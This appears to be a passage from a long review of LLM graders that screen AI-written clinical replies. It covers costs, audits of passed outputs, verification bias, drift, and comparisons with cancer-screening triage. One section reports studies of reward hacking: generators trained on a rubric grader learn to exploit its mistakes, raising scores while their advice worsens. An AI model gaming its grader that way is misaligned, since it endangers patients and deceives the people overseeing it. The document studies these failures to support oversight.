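A chain of graders reduces the grading bill, which is one of the smallest items in the monthly budget. If the strong grader costs 12 cents per output, grading all 10,000 costs $1,200. If a first grader costing a tenth of a cent settles 70% of the outputs, the bill falls by $830 to $370. But if the chain's catch rate is one percentage point lower, 1.6 more errors escape each month, so the hospital saves only about $500 per additional missed error. Lowering the false alarm rate by one point would save $2,450 in reviews,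 more than the whole grading bill. Chains make more sense in testing before release, where a developer may grade millions of answers and no patient is waiting for them.

### Costs that budgets leave out

Labelled data can cost more than several months of reviews. In the Mayo study, two physicians classified each of the 1,285 exchanges. At $25 per reading, that would cost about $64,000, not counting the time spent settling disagreements or writing and labelling 132 practice questions. Data in other languages needs further work. Rutunda and colleagues paid nurses about $0.48 to check and sort each question, and linguists about $1.13 to correct its transcript. The project also had to pay for checking the 21% of questions that the nurses rejected.

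Training a grader requires extra computing, sometimes for little benefit. Croxford and colleagues trained the open model Mixtral 8×22B in two stages, which took 24 and 60 hours per run on two high-end graphics processors, but the model's agreement with physicians barely improved.

The hospital also has to audit outputs that passed and repeat its validation when the generator or grader changes, which can happen without notice. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that later requests to the same model name may return different verdicts, because most of the names they used didn't specify a fixed version. A fixed version, or an open model on the hospital's own computers, at least lets the hospital choose when to revalidate.

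Suppose the hospital audits 300 passed outputs a month. Twice a year, it also labels 3,000 random outputs, about the number needed to find 59 errors at 2% prevalence. One clinician reads each output at the usual $25.

| Monthly cost | 10,000 outputs a month | 1,000 outputs a month |
|---|---|---|
| Grading at 12 cents | $1,200 | $120 |
| Reviewing flagged outputs | $17,700 | $1,770 |
| Auditing 300 passed outputs | $7,500 | $7,500 |
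| Labelling 3,000 outputs twice a year | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Total | $38,900 | $21,900 |
| Full review instead | $250,000 | $25,000 |

These items more than double the pipeline's cost for the larger service, but most of the saving remains. The smaller service saves only about $3,100 a month, or roughly $2,000 for each extra escaped error. Full review would be cheaper below about 870 outputs a month. Small departments could share validation costs if they use the same generator and grader for the same task, but each would still need to check that the results hold for its own patients.

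Review also delays replies, including acceptable ones. About three-quarters of the flagged outputs in the monthly budget are false alarms, so most of the patients kept waiting would otherwise have received a correct reply immediately. Waiting times rise steeply as reviewers approach full capacity. If flags arrive at random and one clinician takes ten minutes per review on average, with random variation, a standard queueing formula gives an average time from flag to decision of 20 minutes at three flags per hour, one hour at five, and two hours at five and a half. The hospital therefore has to pay for some idle reviewer time, and for night cover if replies can't wait until morning.

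A pipeline's budget can leave out work that clinic staff still have to do. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, Kaumenova (2026) used simulated conversations to test a filter that replaced each flagged answer with a message telling the patient to contact their healthcare provider. In a test of 252 answers, the best grader caught 58% of the errors, and 56% of the answers it flagged were wrong. These rates imply that the filter would have replaced about 41 answers, 18 of which were correct. At that rate, a service with 10,000 such answers a month would send about 1,600 of these messages. Clinic staff would have to answer the question from scratch for each patient who called, and patients who didn't call might prepare wrongly and have to postpone the procedure.

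## Auditing the outputs that the grader passed

If clinicians read only flagged outputs, a hospital can count the grader's false alarms but not its misses. To learn how many errors reach patients, clinicians also have to read some of the outputs that the grader passed.

### Verification bias

Take the 1,000 invented replies from the first table, but suppose clinicians read only the 114 that the grader flagged. They find 16 wrong and 98 acceptable. The hospital can't work out the catch rate, because it doesn't know how many errors there are in all. Each row below fits what the clinicians saw:

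| Errors among the 886 passed replies | All errors | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 100% |
| 4 | 20 | 80% |
| 16 | 32 | 50% |
| 64 | 80 | 20% |

Diagnostic researchers call the resulting distortion verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a high PSA level, so they know little about how many men with a low level have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that studies that verify only positive results overstate sensitivity and understate specificity. If the hospital in the example used only the 114 replies its clinicians had read, it would calculate a catch rate and a false alarm rate of 100%, because the grader flagged all of them.

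Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review in which 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals had this bias.

Checking passed outputs by a weaker method than flagged ones can still miss the grader's errors. A hospital might have clinicians review every flagged output but rely on complaints to find errors among the rest. If a passed reply leads a patient to stop a blood thinner too late and the patient bleeds during surgery, the patient may never connect the bleeding with the reply, so the hospital would count it as correct.

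### What the Finnish study could and could not show

In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records*, Llama-3.1-70B answered 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had undergone breast cancer screening, diagnosis or treatment. The grader, a simple text-matching program, passed an answer if it contained the option an oncologist had chosen and no other. It marked 78 answers wrong. The same oncologist reviewed those 78 without seeing the earlier labels and found clinically significant errors in 48, minor errors in 15 and no error in 15.

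This review shows that 81% of the flags marked real errors. It also shows that at least 2.9% of all the answers contained a clinically significant error. The study reports this figure as the error rate, but it is strictly a minimum, because the review left out nearly all of the 1,586 passed answers. Even a small error rate among those would change the result considerably:

| Passed answers with a clinically significant error | Catch rate for such errors | Error rate among all answers |
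|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 75% | 3.8% |
| 3% | 50% | 5.7% |

The true figures are probably near the top of the table. Most answers were a single word or number, so the program would rarely pass a wrong answer unless the oncologist's label was also wrong. But the 15 reversals show that the labels or the matching sometimes failed, and a wrong label can make the program pass a wrong answer as easily as fail a right one. The oncologist labelled 1,927 questions twice, two months apart, and gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the questions where the two answers differed, which removed many careless mistakes but probably also some of the hardest questions.

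A second check covered some of the answers that the grader passed. The researchers asked every question in two wordings, and the oncologist reviewed 38 pairs in which one answer was right and the other wrong. After three corrections, 16 pairs contained a clinically significant error and 19 a minor one. This shows that rephrasing a question can turn a correct answer into a dangerous one. The check can't reveal mistakes that the model made under both wordings, which are the ones a wrong label would hide. Reviewing a random sample of 300 passed answers would have been more informative. If the oncologist had found no errors in it, the catch rate would very probably have been at least 75%.

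### A random sample, mixed into the queue

The remedy is an audit sample, in which software picks passed outputs at random and adds them unmarked to the clinicians' queue. Laboratories similarly recheck some cervical smears that a first reader called normal. The choice has to be random because people tend to pick convenient cases. When Taylor and colleagues asked 31 physicians to assess 20 AI-drafted notes each, most assessed fewer, despite repeated reminders. The median was 11, though some physicians had produced only ten notes during the pilot and could not have reached 20. The physicians assessed notes from their own visits, and if they skipped the assessment on busy days, the sample may have left out the notes they had checked least carefully.

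The audited outputs should carry no mark because clinicians who know that the grader passed an output will expect it to be correct. In the first example, adding 30 passed replies to the 114 flagged ones would lower the share of errors in the queue only from 14% to 11%, so clinicians would still have reason to read carefully. The hospital should hold the audited outputs until a clinician has read them, since a label such as "already sent" would show that the grader had passed them. Holding them also protects those patients, but it causes a delay. If the screen shows the grader's reason after the clinician's first decision, the audit should count only that decision.

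The audit lets us estimate the catch rate. Suppose the grader flags 708 of a month's 10,000 outputs and clinicians confirm 180 errors among them. They also audit 1,000 of the 9,292 passed outputs and find two errors. Each audited output represents about 9.3 passed ones, so the grader missed about 18.6 errors, and its catch rate is 180 / 198.6, or about 91%. Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction for verification bias, which is based on scaling up each group in this way.

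The estimated catch rate is rough. It would have been 95% if the audit had found one error instead of two, and 87% if it had found three. The 95% confidence interval runs from 73% to 99%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate when there are few false negatives* describes this problem, and a good grader normally has few false negatives. The error rate among passed outputs is easier to estimate precisely than the catch rate, and closer to what patients experience.

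### How many outputs to audit

The exact bound used to set the threshold has a simple approximation. With no errors in *n* audited outputs, the bound solves (1 − *R*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *R*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *R*, ln(1 − *R*) is close to −*R*, so:

*R* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 requires 3,000 clean outputs. At 300 audited outputs a month and $25 per reading, that would take ten months and cost $75,000, and the developer may well replace the generator in the meantime.

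A pipeline whose true error rate is below the limit can also fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 2,000, half the limit, an audit of 3,000 outputs has only a 22% chance of finding no errors. Even at 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%. A hospital should therefore plan for a larger audit from the start. If the audit finds one error, it must cover about 4,700 outputs to show that the rate is below the same limit, and if it finds two, about 6,300.

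### Sampling more where the risk is higher

A purely random sample spends most of the auditors' time on harmless outputs. The hospital can instead audit a larger share of risky ones, such as replies about drugs, outputs that scored just below the threshold or messages to patients who need an interpreter. It must then weight the results by the number of passed outputs that each audited one represents. Here is an invented quarter:

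| | Replies about drugs | All other replies |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 3,900 | 24,000 |
| Audited | 600 | 300 |
| Errors found | 12 | 1 |
| Passed replies per audited reply | 6.5 | 80 |
| Estimated errors among passed replies | 78 | 80 |

The weighted error rate is 158 in 27,900, or 0.57%. Without weights, the rate would be 1.4%, or 13 errors in 900 audited replies. But half of the weighted estimate comes from one error among the ordinary replies. If the auditors had found none there, the rate would have been 0.28%, and if they had found two, 0.85%. The hospital therefore can't neglect these low-risk replies and must give every passed output some chance of selection.

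### Errors that auditors miss

Auditors miss errors, as other clinicians do. If they find a share *a* of the errors, the upper bound on the error rate after a clean audit of *n* outputs rises from 3/*n* to 3/(*an*). If auditors find 70% of errors, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 4,300 clean outputs instead of 3,000.

A second clinician should check every reported error before it counts, as with a reference standard. Otherwise, an auditor who wrongly rejects 2% of acceptable outputs would add about 60 false errors in an audit of 3,000 outputs.

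Having two clinicians independently read the same sample also gives a rough estimate of how many errors both missed. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with eight in common, the second has found two-thirds of the first one's errors. Assuming the second clinician also found about two-thirds of all the errors, the total would be about 15, one more than the 14 they found between them. The estimate will be too low if both tend to miss the same kinds of error, such as omitted facts.

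### Combining clinician labels and grader labels

A developer testing a generator before release may have grader verdicts on 10,000 answers but clinician labels on only 1,000 other answers. Two methods combine the verdicts and labels into one estimate of the error rate.

The Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978, is the prevalence formula from the section on thresholds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to LLM judges. Prediction-powered inference is simpler. It measures how much the grader overcounts or undercounts errors on the labelled answers, then subtracts that difference from the flag rate on the large set.

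Suppose the grader flags 31% of the 10,000 answers. Clinicians find 280 errors in the 1,000 labelled answers, a true error rate of 28%. The grader flags 252 of those errors (90%) and 36 of the 720 acceptable answers (5%). In total, it flags 28.8% of the labelled set.

- Rogan–Gladen: (31% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 30.6%
- Prediction-powered inference: 31% − (28.8% − 28%) = 30.2%

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is the more precise of the two in large samples. They also study a tuned version that gives the grader less weight when its verdicts say little about the clinicians'. Their formulas give the following margins of error for 1,000 labelled and 10,000 graded answers, using the Mayo Clinic grader's catch rate of 90.2% and false alarm rate of 5.4%:

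| Method | Margin if 27.8% of answers are wrong | Margin if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician labels alone | ±2.8 points | ±0.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±2.1 | ±1.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±1.8 | ±1.5 |
| Tuned version | ±1.7 | ±0.8 |

When errors are common, the grader's verdicts help a lot, and the tuned version is as precise as about 2,800 clinician labels. At a 2% error rate, the first two methods are worse than ignoring the grader, because most of its flags are false alarms and their number varies by chance. A hospital using the grader live can do better because its clinicians already read every flag. If they also audited 1,000 outputs that the grader passed, the margin would be about ±0.3 points.

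Prediction-powered inference needs the labelled answers to be a random sample of the answers under test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased even if the labelled set has a different share of errors from the test set, provided that the grader's catch rate and false alarm rate are the same in both. In that case, a developer could label extra errors to measure the catch rate well, or reuse old labels for a new generator.

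Reusing old labels is risky when the generator changes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares the same judge's performance on answers from two generators. Its measure is the share of right answers the judge accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying a single correction to both generators made the better one look clearly worse. These were exam questions rather than clinical outputs, but the results give hospitals a reason to label new answers whenever the generator changes.

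### Planted errors as a continuous test

Natural errors turn up slowly in audits, so the hospital can also test the grader with the planted errors it uses to test clinicians. It inserts errors into copies of correct outputs and feeds the copies into the pipeline ahead of the grader. If the grader flags 85 of 100 planted errors and clinicians correct 70 of those 85, the grader's catch rate is 85%, the clinicians' is 82% and the pipeline's is 70%. The hospital can then see whether the grader or the clinicians need attention. Running the same copies through each new version of the grader costs only a few dollars.

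*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test in which researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how an automated rubric score changed. Removing the most important recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points, while rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved it by about one point. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. A few hundred edits were enough to show that the score barely drops for the most dangerous omissions, which matters to anyone planning to use it as a safety screen.

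Planted errors can't replace the audit, because they cover only mistakes that somebody thought of, and a developer who keeps adjusting the grader until it catches them will learn little from the next run. They also have to stay rare, since 100 of them in the monthly example would raise the share of flagged outputs that are wrong from 25% to 33%. The safeguard that keeps planted errors from reaching patients and records must also cover those that the grader passes.

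### Change over time

An audit describes the pipeline as it was when the audited outputs passed through it. The developer may later update the generator or the grader, the hospital may revise its guidance, or a new clinic may bring in different patients. Li and colleagues found that none of the 49 studies in their scoping review had tested whether a grader's performance stayed stable over time.

Clinician labels arrive slowly, so *Validation is not enough*, a study of how clinical AI deteriorates after deployment, covers signals that need no labels, such as missing data, shifts in the distribution of scores and changes in how often alerts fire. The obvious signal for a grader is its referral rate, but this is ambiguous. If the error rate doubled from 2% to 4%, the referral rate of the invented grader in the first table would rise only from 11.4% to 12.8%. A rise in the false alarm rate from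 10% to 11.4% would have the same effect. If the grader's catch rate fell by half, the referral rate would drop to 10.6%, which might look like an improvement. A hospital can use such signals to decide when to audit more, but not to work out what has gone wrong.

Clinicians' habits also change. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking both heavily edited and unedited notes as a sign of how carefully physicians review them. In their pilot, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. A sudden rise in unedited notes should also prompt an audit, because it could mean either that the notes have improved or that physicians are reviewing them less carefully.

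A grader's measured performance can fall without the service getting worse. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that a model's measured performance can fall because people act on its predictions. If an alert leads doctors to prevent the event it predicted, the prediction looks wrong. A grader's catch rate can fall in a similar way. Suppose a grader flags 16 of 20 errors in 1,000 outputs, and the developer fixes the causes of eight of those 16. Twelve errors remain. The grader flags eight and misses the same four as before, so its catch rate falls from 80% to 67%.

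### Generators that learn to pass the grader

The change is more dangerous when developers train the generator on the grader's score. During this training, the generator writes several answers to each question, the grader scores them against a rubric, and the training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The generator can raise its score by giving better answers or by exploiting the grader's mistakes.

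In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical questions and compared the training grader's verdicts with those of three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, all three stronger models rejected many of the rubric criteria that it newly marked as met, 39% early in training and 65% by the end. The grader's common mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion and crediting a statement that the answer never made.

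The training score didn't reveal the problem. It was still rising near the end of training, although the model's score on the separate HealthBench test had peaked at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Using a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, reduced the problem but didn't remove it. The three stronger models still rejected 15% to 21% of the new credits it gave, and that share did not trend upward.

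*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered its score on separate physician-written criteria from 54.1 to 26.0. The criteria include whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The trained model's answers were four times as long as the untrained model's, and in one case the advice to call emergency services came after more than 2,000 characters. An AI judge scored both measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the untrained model also did better in two other comparisons that used no rubric.

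Much of the damage came from adding up points, which lets a model make up for missing crucial advice by mentioning many minor things. When the researchers gave credit only for whole groups of related criteria, and cancelled that credit for serious failures, the rubric score rose to 35.0 and the physician-criteria score to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's physician-criteria score of 54.1.

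A hospital should therefore find out whether the developer trained the generator using the same grader or one from the same family. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a judge from the training grader's family recorded a smaller loss than an unrelated judge. After training, it passed answers that the unrelated judge failed on nearly half of the physicians' criteria, up from about a quarter before training. Choosing prompts or model versions by how many outputs the grader passes creates the same pressure, though weaker. In both cases, the hospital needs to measure the catch rate again, using the final generator's outputs and clinician labels that the developer has never used.

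### When to revalidate or return to full review

There is no accepted standard for when a hospital should step in. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, lists open research questions that include which metrics should trigger action and how to audit when labels are scarce. Hospitals therefore have to write their own rules, preferably before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away poor results.

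After a known change, such as a new version of the generator or grader, a new prompt, revised guidance or a new group of patients, the hospital should retest the grader on labelled outputs and planted errors before relying on it again. Until the results are in, clinicians can read every output that the change affects.

A hospital needs a numerical rule for responding to an unexpected rise in errors among passed outputs. Suppose it tolerates errors in 1% of these outputs, audits 300 of them a month, and returns to full review if it finds three or more errors.

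| True error rate among passed outputs | Chance of triggering full review in a given month |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% |
| 1% | 58% |
| 2% | 94% |

A pipeline that works well would trigger the rule by chance about once every three and a half years. One exactly at the limit would usually trigger it within three months, and one that has drifted to 2% would very probably trigger it in the first month.

If an audit finds even one error that could have killed someone, the hospital should send all outputs of that type to clinicians and search earlier ones for the same mistake, because other patients may still be following the wrong advice.

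Full review of 10,000 outputs a month, at ten minutes each, takes about 1,670 hours, compared with 118 hours for the flagged outputs alone. A hospital that has moved its clinicians to other work can't quickly bring back the ten full-time reviewers this requires. Its realistic options are to switch the generator off or restrict it to a few harmless topics. Poursoltan and colleagues include both suspending a system and narrowing its scope among the possible responses. Before screening resumes, the pipeline should pass the same test it had to pass before launch, using newly labelled outputs.

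Published accounts of deployed systems seldom describe such audits. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of clinical AI deployments in 12 studies. Nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the system after launch. Some of the hospitals may have had such arrangements without publishing them. There is also little guidance. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse and heterogeneous. Evans (2026) reviewed frameworks for clinical decision support and found none that suggested involving health professionals in surveillance after a product reaches the market.

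## What cervical and breast screening show about filtering before expert reading

Long before hospitals had language models, cancer screening programmes used software to decide which cases experts would read, and researchers have followed some of the patients to see what the software missed. The software examines images of cells, breasts or retinas rather than another model's text, so we can't use its error rates to predict how an LLM grader will perform. But these trials show how to count errors in the cases that a filter removes.

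### Cervical slides that nobody reads

In cervical screening, a trained screener searches a glass slide of cells from the cervix for abnormal ones. A machine called FocalPoint first scans each slide and ranks it by how likely it is to contain abnormal cells. It classes up to 25% of slides, those with the lowest risk, as "no further review", and the laboratory can report these as negative and archive them unread. This is equivalent to a grader passing an output. On the remaining slides, the machine directs the screener to ten places, and the screener examines the whole slide only if one of them looks abnormal.

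*MAVARIC* (Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, 2011) used samples from 73,266 women in Greater Manchester to test FocalPoint and a rival machine that doesn't rank slides. Staff read a third of the slides only manually. They read the rest both manually and with a machine, and the worse result determined the woman's care. This protected the women and meant that people also read the slides FocalPoint would have archived. Women with worrying results had a closer examination, with a biopsy if necessary. The trial counted cancers and precancerous changes serious enough to treat.

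Among the slides read both ways, manual reading found 660 of these serious cases and machine-assisted reading found 608, or 8% fewer (confidence interval 5% to 11%). Screeners could read 60% to 80% more slides a day with the machines, but the cost per case found was almost the same. Kitchener and colleagues advised against adopting machine-assisted reading.

Most of the loss came from slides that were not archived. Reviewers re-examined 61 serious cases that only manual reading had caught. In 46 of them, the machine had shown the abnormal cells to a screener, who had not recognised them. In the other 15, the machine had not shown the cells, and six of those slides were in the "no further review" class. The reviewers thought screeners had trouble judging cells without seeing the rest of the slide. Clinicians who see only the passage a grader flags could have the same trouble, so they need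 easy access to the whole output and record.

The "no further review" class did much better than the machine-assisted reading. The first row below shows its result in the trial, and the other rows show what would have happened if the laboratory had also archived the next-lowest groups in FocalPoint's ranking.

| Slides archived unread | Share of all slides | Serious cases among them (of 321) |
|---|---|---|
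| "No further review" only | 22% | 10 (3%) |
| Plus the lowest-ranked group of the rest | 39% | 28 (9%) |
| Plus the next group | 54% | 46 (14%) |
| Plus the next group | 70% | 75 (23%) |

Kitchener and colleagues call the class very reliable and suggest considering it as a way to save staff time. In routine screening samples, it contained only two of 222 serious cases. But a hospital with a strict limit on missed errors would need more evidence, because those two cases were among 3,740 archived slides, which is too few to show that the true rate of serious cases is below 1 in 1,000.

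The laboratory also gave these slides a rapid review, in which a screener looks over the whole slide in about 90 seconds. The rapid review would have caught none of the four most serious cases in the class. A quick look at AI outputs that the automated grader passed could be just as poor a substitute for a proper audit.

*Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)* could not count cases that both readings missed, because women with two negative results went back to routine screening. To express the loss as 6.3 percentage points, the researchers had to assume that manual reading finds 79% of serious cases. An earlier Italian study by Troni and colleagues, which Kitchener and colleagues cite, checked negative results against the next smear. Of 33,646 women with a negative result, 30,658 returned for another test. Serious cases were not significantly more common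 among women whose first smear had been read with a machine's help.

Newer software may do better. *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening* covers 700,000 women and reports that AI-assisted reading found more serious cases than manual reading. It also reports that cytologists confirmed over 99% of the results AI had classed as normal. This figure has the same weakness as percent agreement, because serious cases are rare (about 1.5% of women in MAVARIC).

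### Rechecking a tenth of the negative slides

US federal rules require laboratories to recheck at least 10% of the cervical cases that their screeners read as negative. A supervisor or another qualified screener does the second reading. The rechecked cases must include some chosen at random and some from women with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer.

Suppose a screener reads 10,000 slides, of which 150 show serious disease, and misses 20% of those. A random 10% recheck would include about three of the 30 missed cases, and a reviewer who catches 80% would find two or three. If the screener missed 40%, the reviewer would find about five. The recheck can expose a very poor screener, but only after a year or so of slides, and it leaves more than 90% of the missed cases uncorrected. It finds more missed cases when it deliberately includes slides from high-risk women.

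When a woman has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the rules also require the laboratory to look for earlier mistakes by re-examining any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. A hospital could review AI messages in a similar way. For example, if a patient bleeds unexpectedly during surgery, staff could check what the assistant had told the patient about blood thinners.

### MASAI: one radiologist or two

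In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, AI software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Mammograms that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring images.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to standard double reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates and a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) adds interval cancers, the outcome that best exposes misses. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

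| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported reading, 82 compared with 93, but chance could explain the difference. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. It narrowly met that standard, since the confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher.

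The rise in sensitivity is also hard to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which.

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram with the software's help, so the trial doesn't show that low-risk cases can go unread. The trial's first author says in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* that the results don't support replacing health professionals. A hospital that sends patients outputs that pass automated grading, without any clinician reading them, goes further than MASAI tested.

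### Mammograms without a radiologist

Like the evidence for CoDoC, much of the evidence on leaving low-risk mammograms unread comes from stored images. The largest of three such studies, *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, used images from 99,489 Norwegian participants. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used a smaller sample with extra cancer cases, and *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* is an earlier Swedish study. All three calculated what would happen if radiologists never saw images with low AI scores.

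| Study and scores left unread | Images left unread | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, large study, 1–5 | 55% | 15 of 688 (2.2%) | – |
| Norway, large study, 1–7 | 71% | 21 of 688 (3.1%) | – |
| Norway, cancer-enriched sample, 1–5 | 54% | 15 of 949 (1.6%) | 74 of 305 (24.3%) |
| Sweden, 1–5 | 53% | 7 of 68 (10.3%) | – |

In the Swedish study, a panel of radiologists judged six of the seven missed cancers clearly visible. The study's estimate of the share of cancers missed is the least precise, with a confidence interval of 3% to 18%.

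In the enriched sample, the software caught 98.4% of the cancers that radiologists had found. Adding interval cancers to the reference standard lowers its catch rate to 92.9%. Radiologists had missed those cancers too, and some may not have been visible, so leaving the images unread would not necessarily have delayed any diagnosis. But a grader measured only against errors that clinicians noticed could likewise look better than it is.

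*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found a similar pattern when it compared the software version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to more of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%), but still gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed. A threshold of 10 therefore selects different cases in the two versions, so a hospital that updates its software is no longer using quite the system that MASAI tested.

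Prospective evidence on AI reading alone is more encouraging. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* summarises the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which radiologists and AI assessed the same mammograms. Reading by AI alone led to 98% as many cancers being detected as reading by two radiologists (confidence interval 93% to 104%). This comparison includes only cancers found at screening, so it doesn't measure how many both methods missed.

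de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, used AI to look for such misses in Scotland. Two human readers first assessed mammograms from 10,889 women without seeing the AI's opinion, and routine screening found 106 cancers. The AI flagged 1,345 mammograms that the readers had cleared, and a further review of these led to 11 more cancer diagnoses. Even two expert readers therefore make an imperfect reference standard.

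In simulations, the AI replaced the second reader when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was clear. This cut reading by 37% without losing any of the 106 cancers. But de Vries and colleagues warn that simulations can't show how readers would behave with a different workload, and the women's three-year follow-up for interval cancers is not yet available. The AI also excluded about 10% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use, so the saving across all women would be smaller. England has begun a much larger trial of AI in breast screening, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

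### Retinal photographs

Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a filter that works much like a clinical grader. If the AI found no sign of disease in a photograph, nobody else would look at it. Three retina specialists had independently read all 6,904 stored photographs. The published results make it possible to calculate how many photographs all three considered diseased and how many of those the AI would have cleared as disease-free.

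| Disease | Photographs a specialist would still read | Diseased according to all three specialists | Of those, passed by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetic retinopathy | 7–8% | 417 | 15 (3.6%) |
| Retinal vein occlusion | 12% | 305 | 0 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 14–17% | 552 | 8 (1.4%) |

The developers had chosen thresholds on other data to catch 99% of each disease. For diabetic retinopathy, the AI missed more than three times as many of these clear cases as that target allows. This supports testing a threshold on a hospital's own cases, separately for each kind of error.

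The AI also saves specialists less reading when it checks for more diseases. When it checked each photograph for all three diseases, specialists still had to read 28% to 30% of the photographs. A photograph with signs of glaucoma could still go unread, because the evaluation covered only those three diseases. Similarly, a grader that checks only for invented facts would pass a note that omits an allergy.

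The study didn't follow the patients, and it left out photographs on which the two specialists serving as the reference disagreed. The first author works for VUNO, which makes the software.

### What carries over to AI-written text

The strongest of these trials could measure misses because disease often becomes apparent later, regardless of the software's output. They also needed many patients. Of the more than 100,000 women in MASAI, only 175 had interval cancers. Without a comparison arm, nobody could have told whether the 82 interval cancers in the AI arm were a good result or a bad one.

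The main studies of graders for AI-written text, from the Mayo Clinic, Essen and Rwanda, compared the graders' judgements with clinicians' and did not follow patients to see whether missed errors caused harm. The randomised trial at the Penda clinics did follow patients, but its software checked clinicians' decisions rather than AI-written text.

Text errors are also harder to trace than cancers. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but when a patient bleeds during surgery, the cause may be unrelated to an AI reply. There is also less time to correct a mistake. A woman with a missed precancerous change may have another smear before cancer develops, whereas a patient who receives the wrong instructions about a blood thinner may have surgery within days. Developers can also train a generator on its grader's scores, which may teach it to produce text that the grader will pass, whereas an X-ray machine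 doesn't adapt its images to the screening software.

A trial that measured harm would need far more outputs than one that counted escaped errors. In the monthly budget above, 40 errors per 10,000 outputs escape full review and 56 escape the pipeline. A trial would need about 29,000 outputs in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, if independent experts could find every escaped error. If only one escaped error in 20 caused harm, and experts could trace each case of harm to the output, a trial that measured harm would need about 590,000 outputs in each arm.

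MAVARIC's paired design is more practical. A hospital whose clinicians already read every output can run the grader alongside them without showing them its grades, then count the errors they find in outputs the grader would have passed. Patients keep their existing protection, and the hospital pays for little beyond the grading. Independent experts would still have to read a sample to find errors that both the grader and the clinicians missed. The hospital would also have to test separately whether clinicians read more or less carefully once they see only flagged outputs, because this design can't measure that.

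## How work is divided in current services and rules

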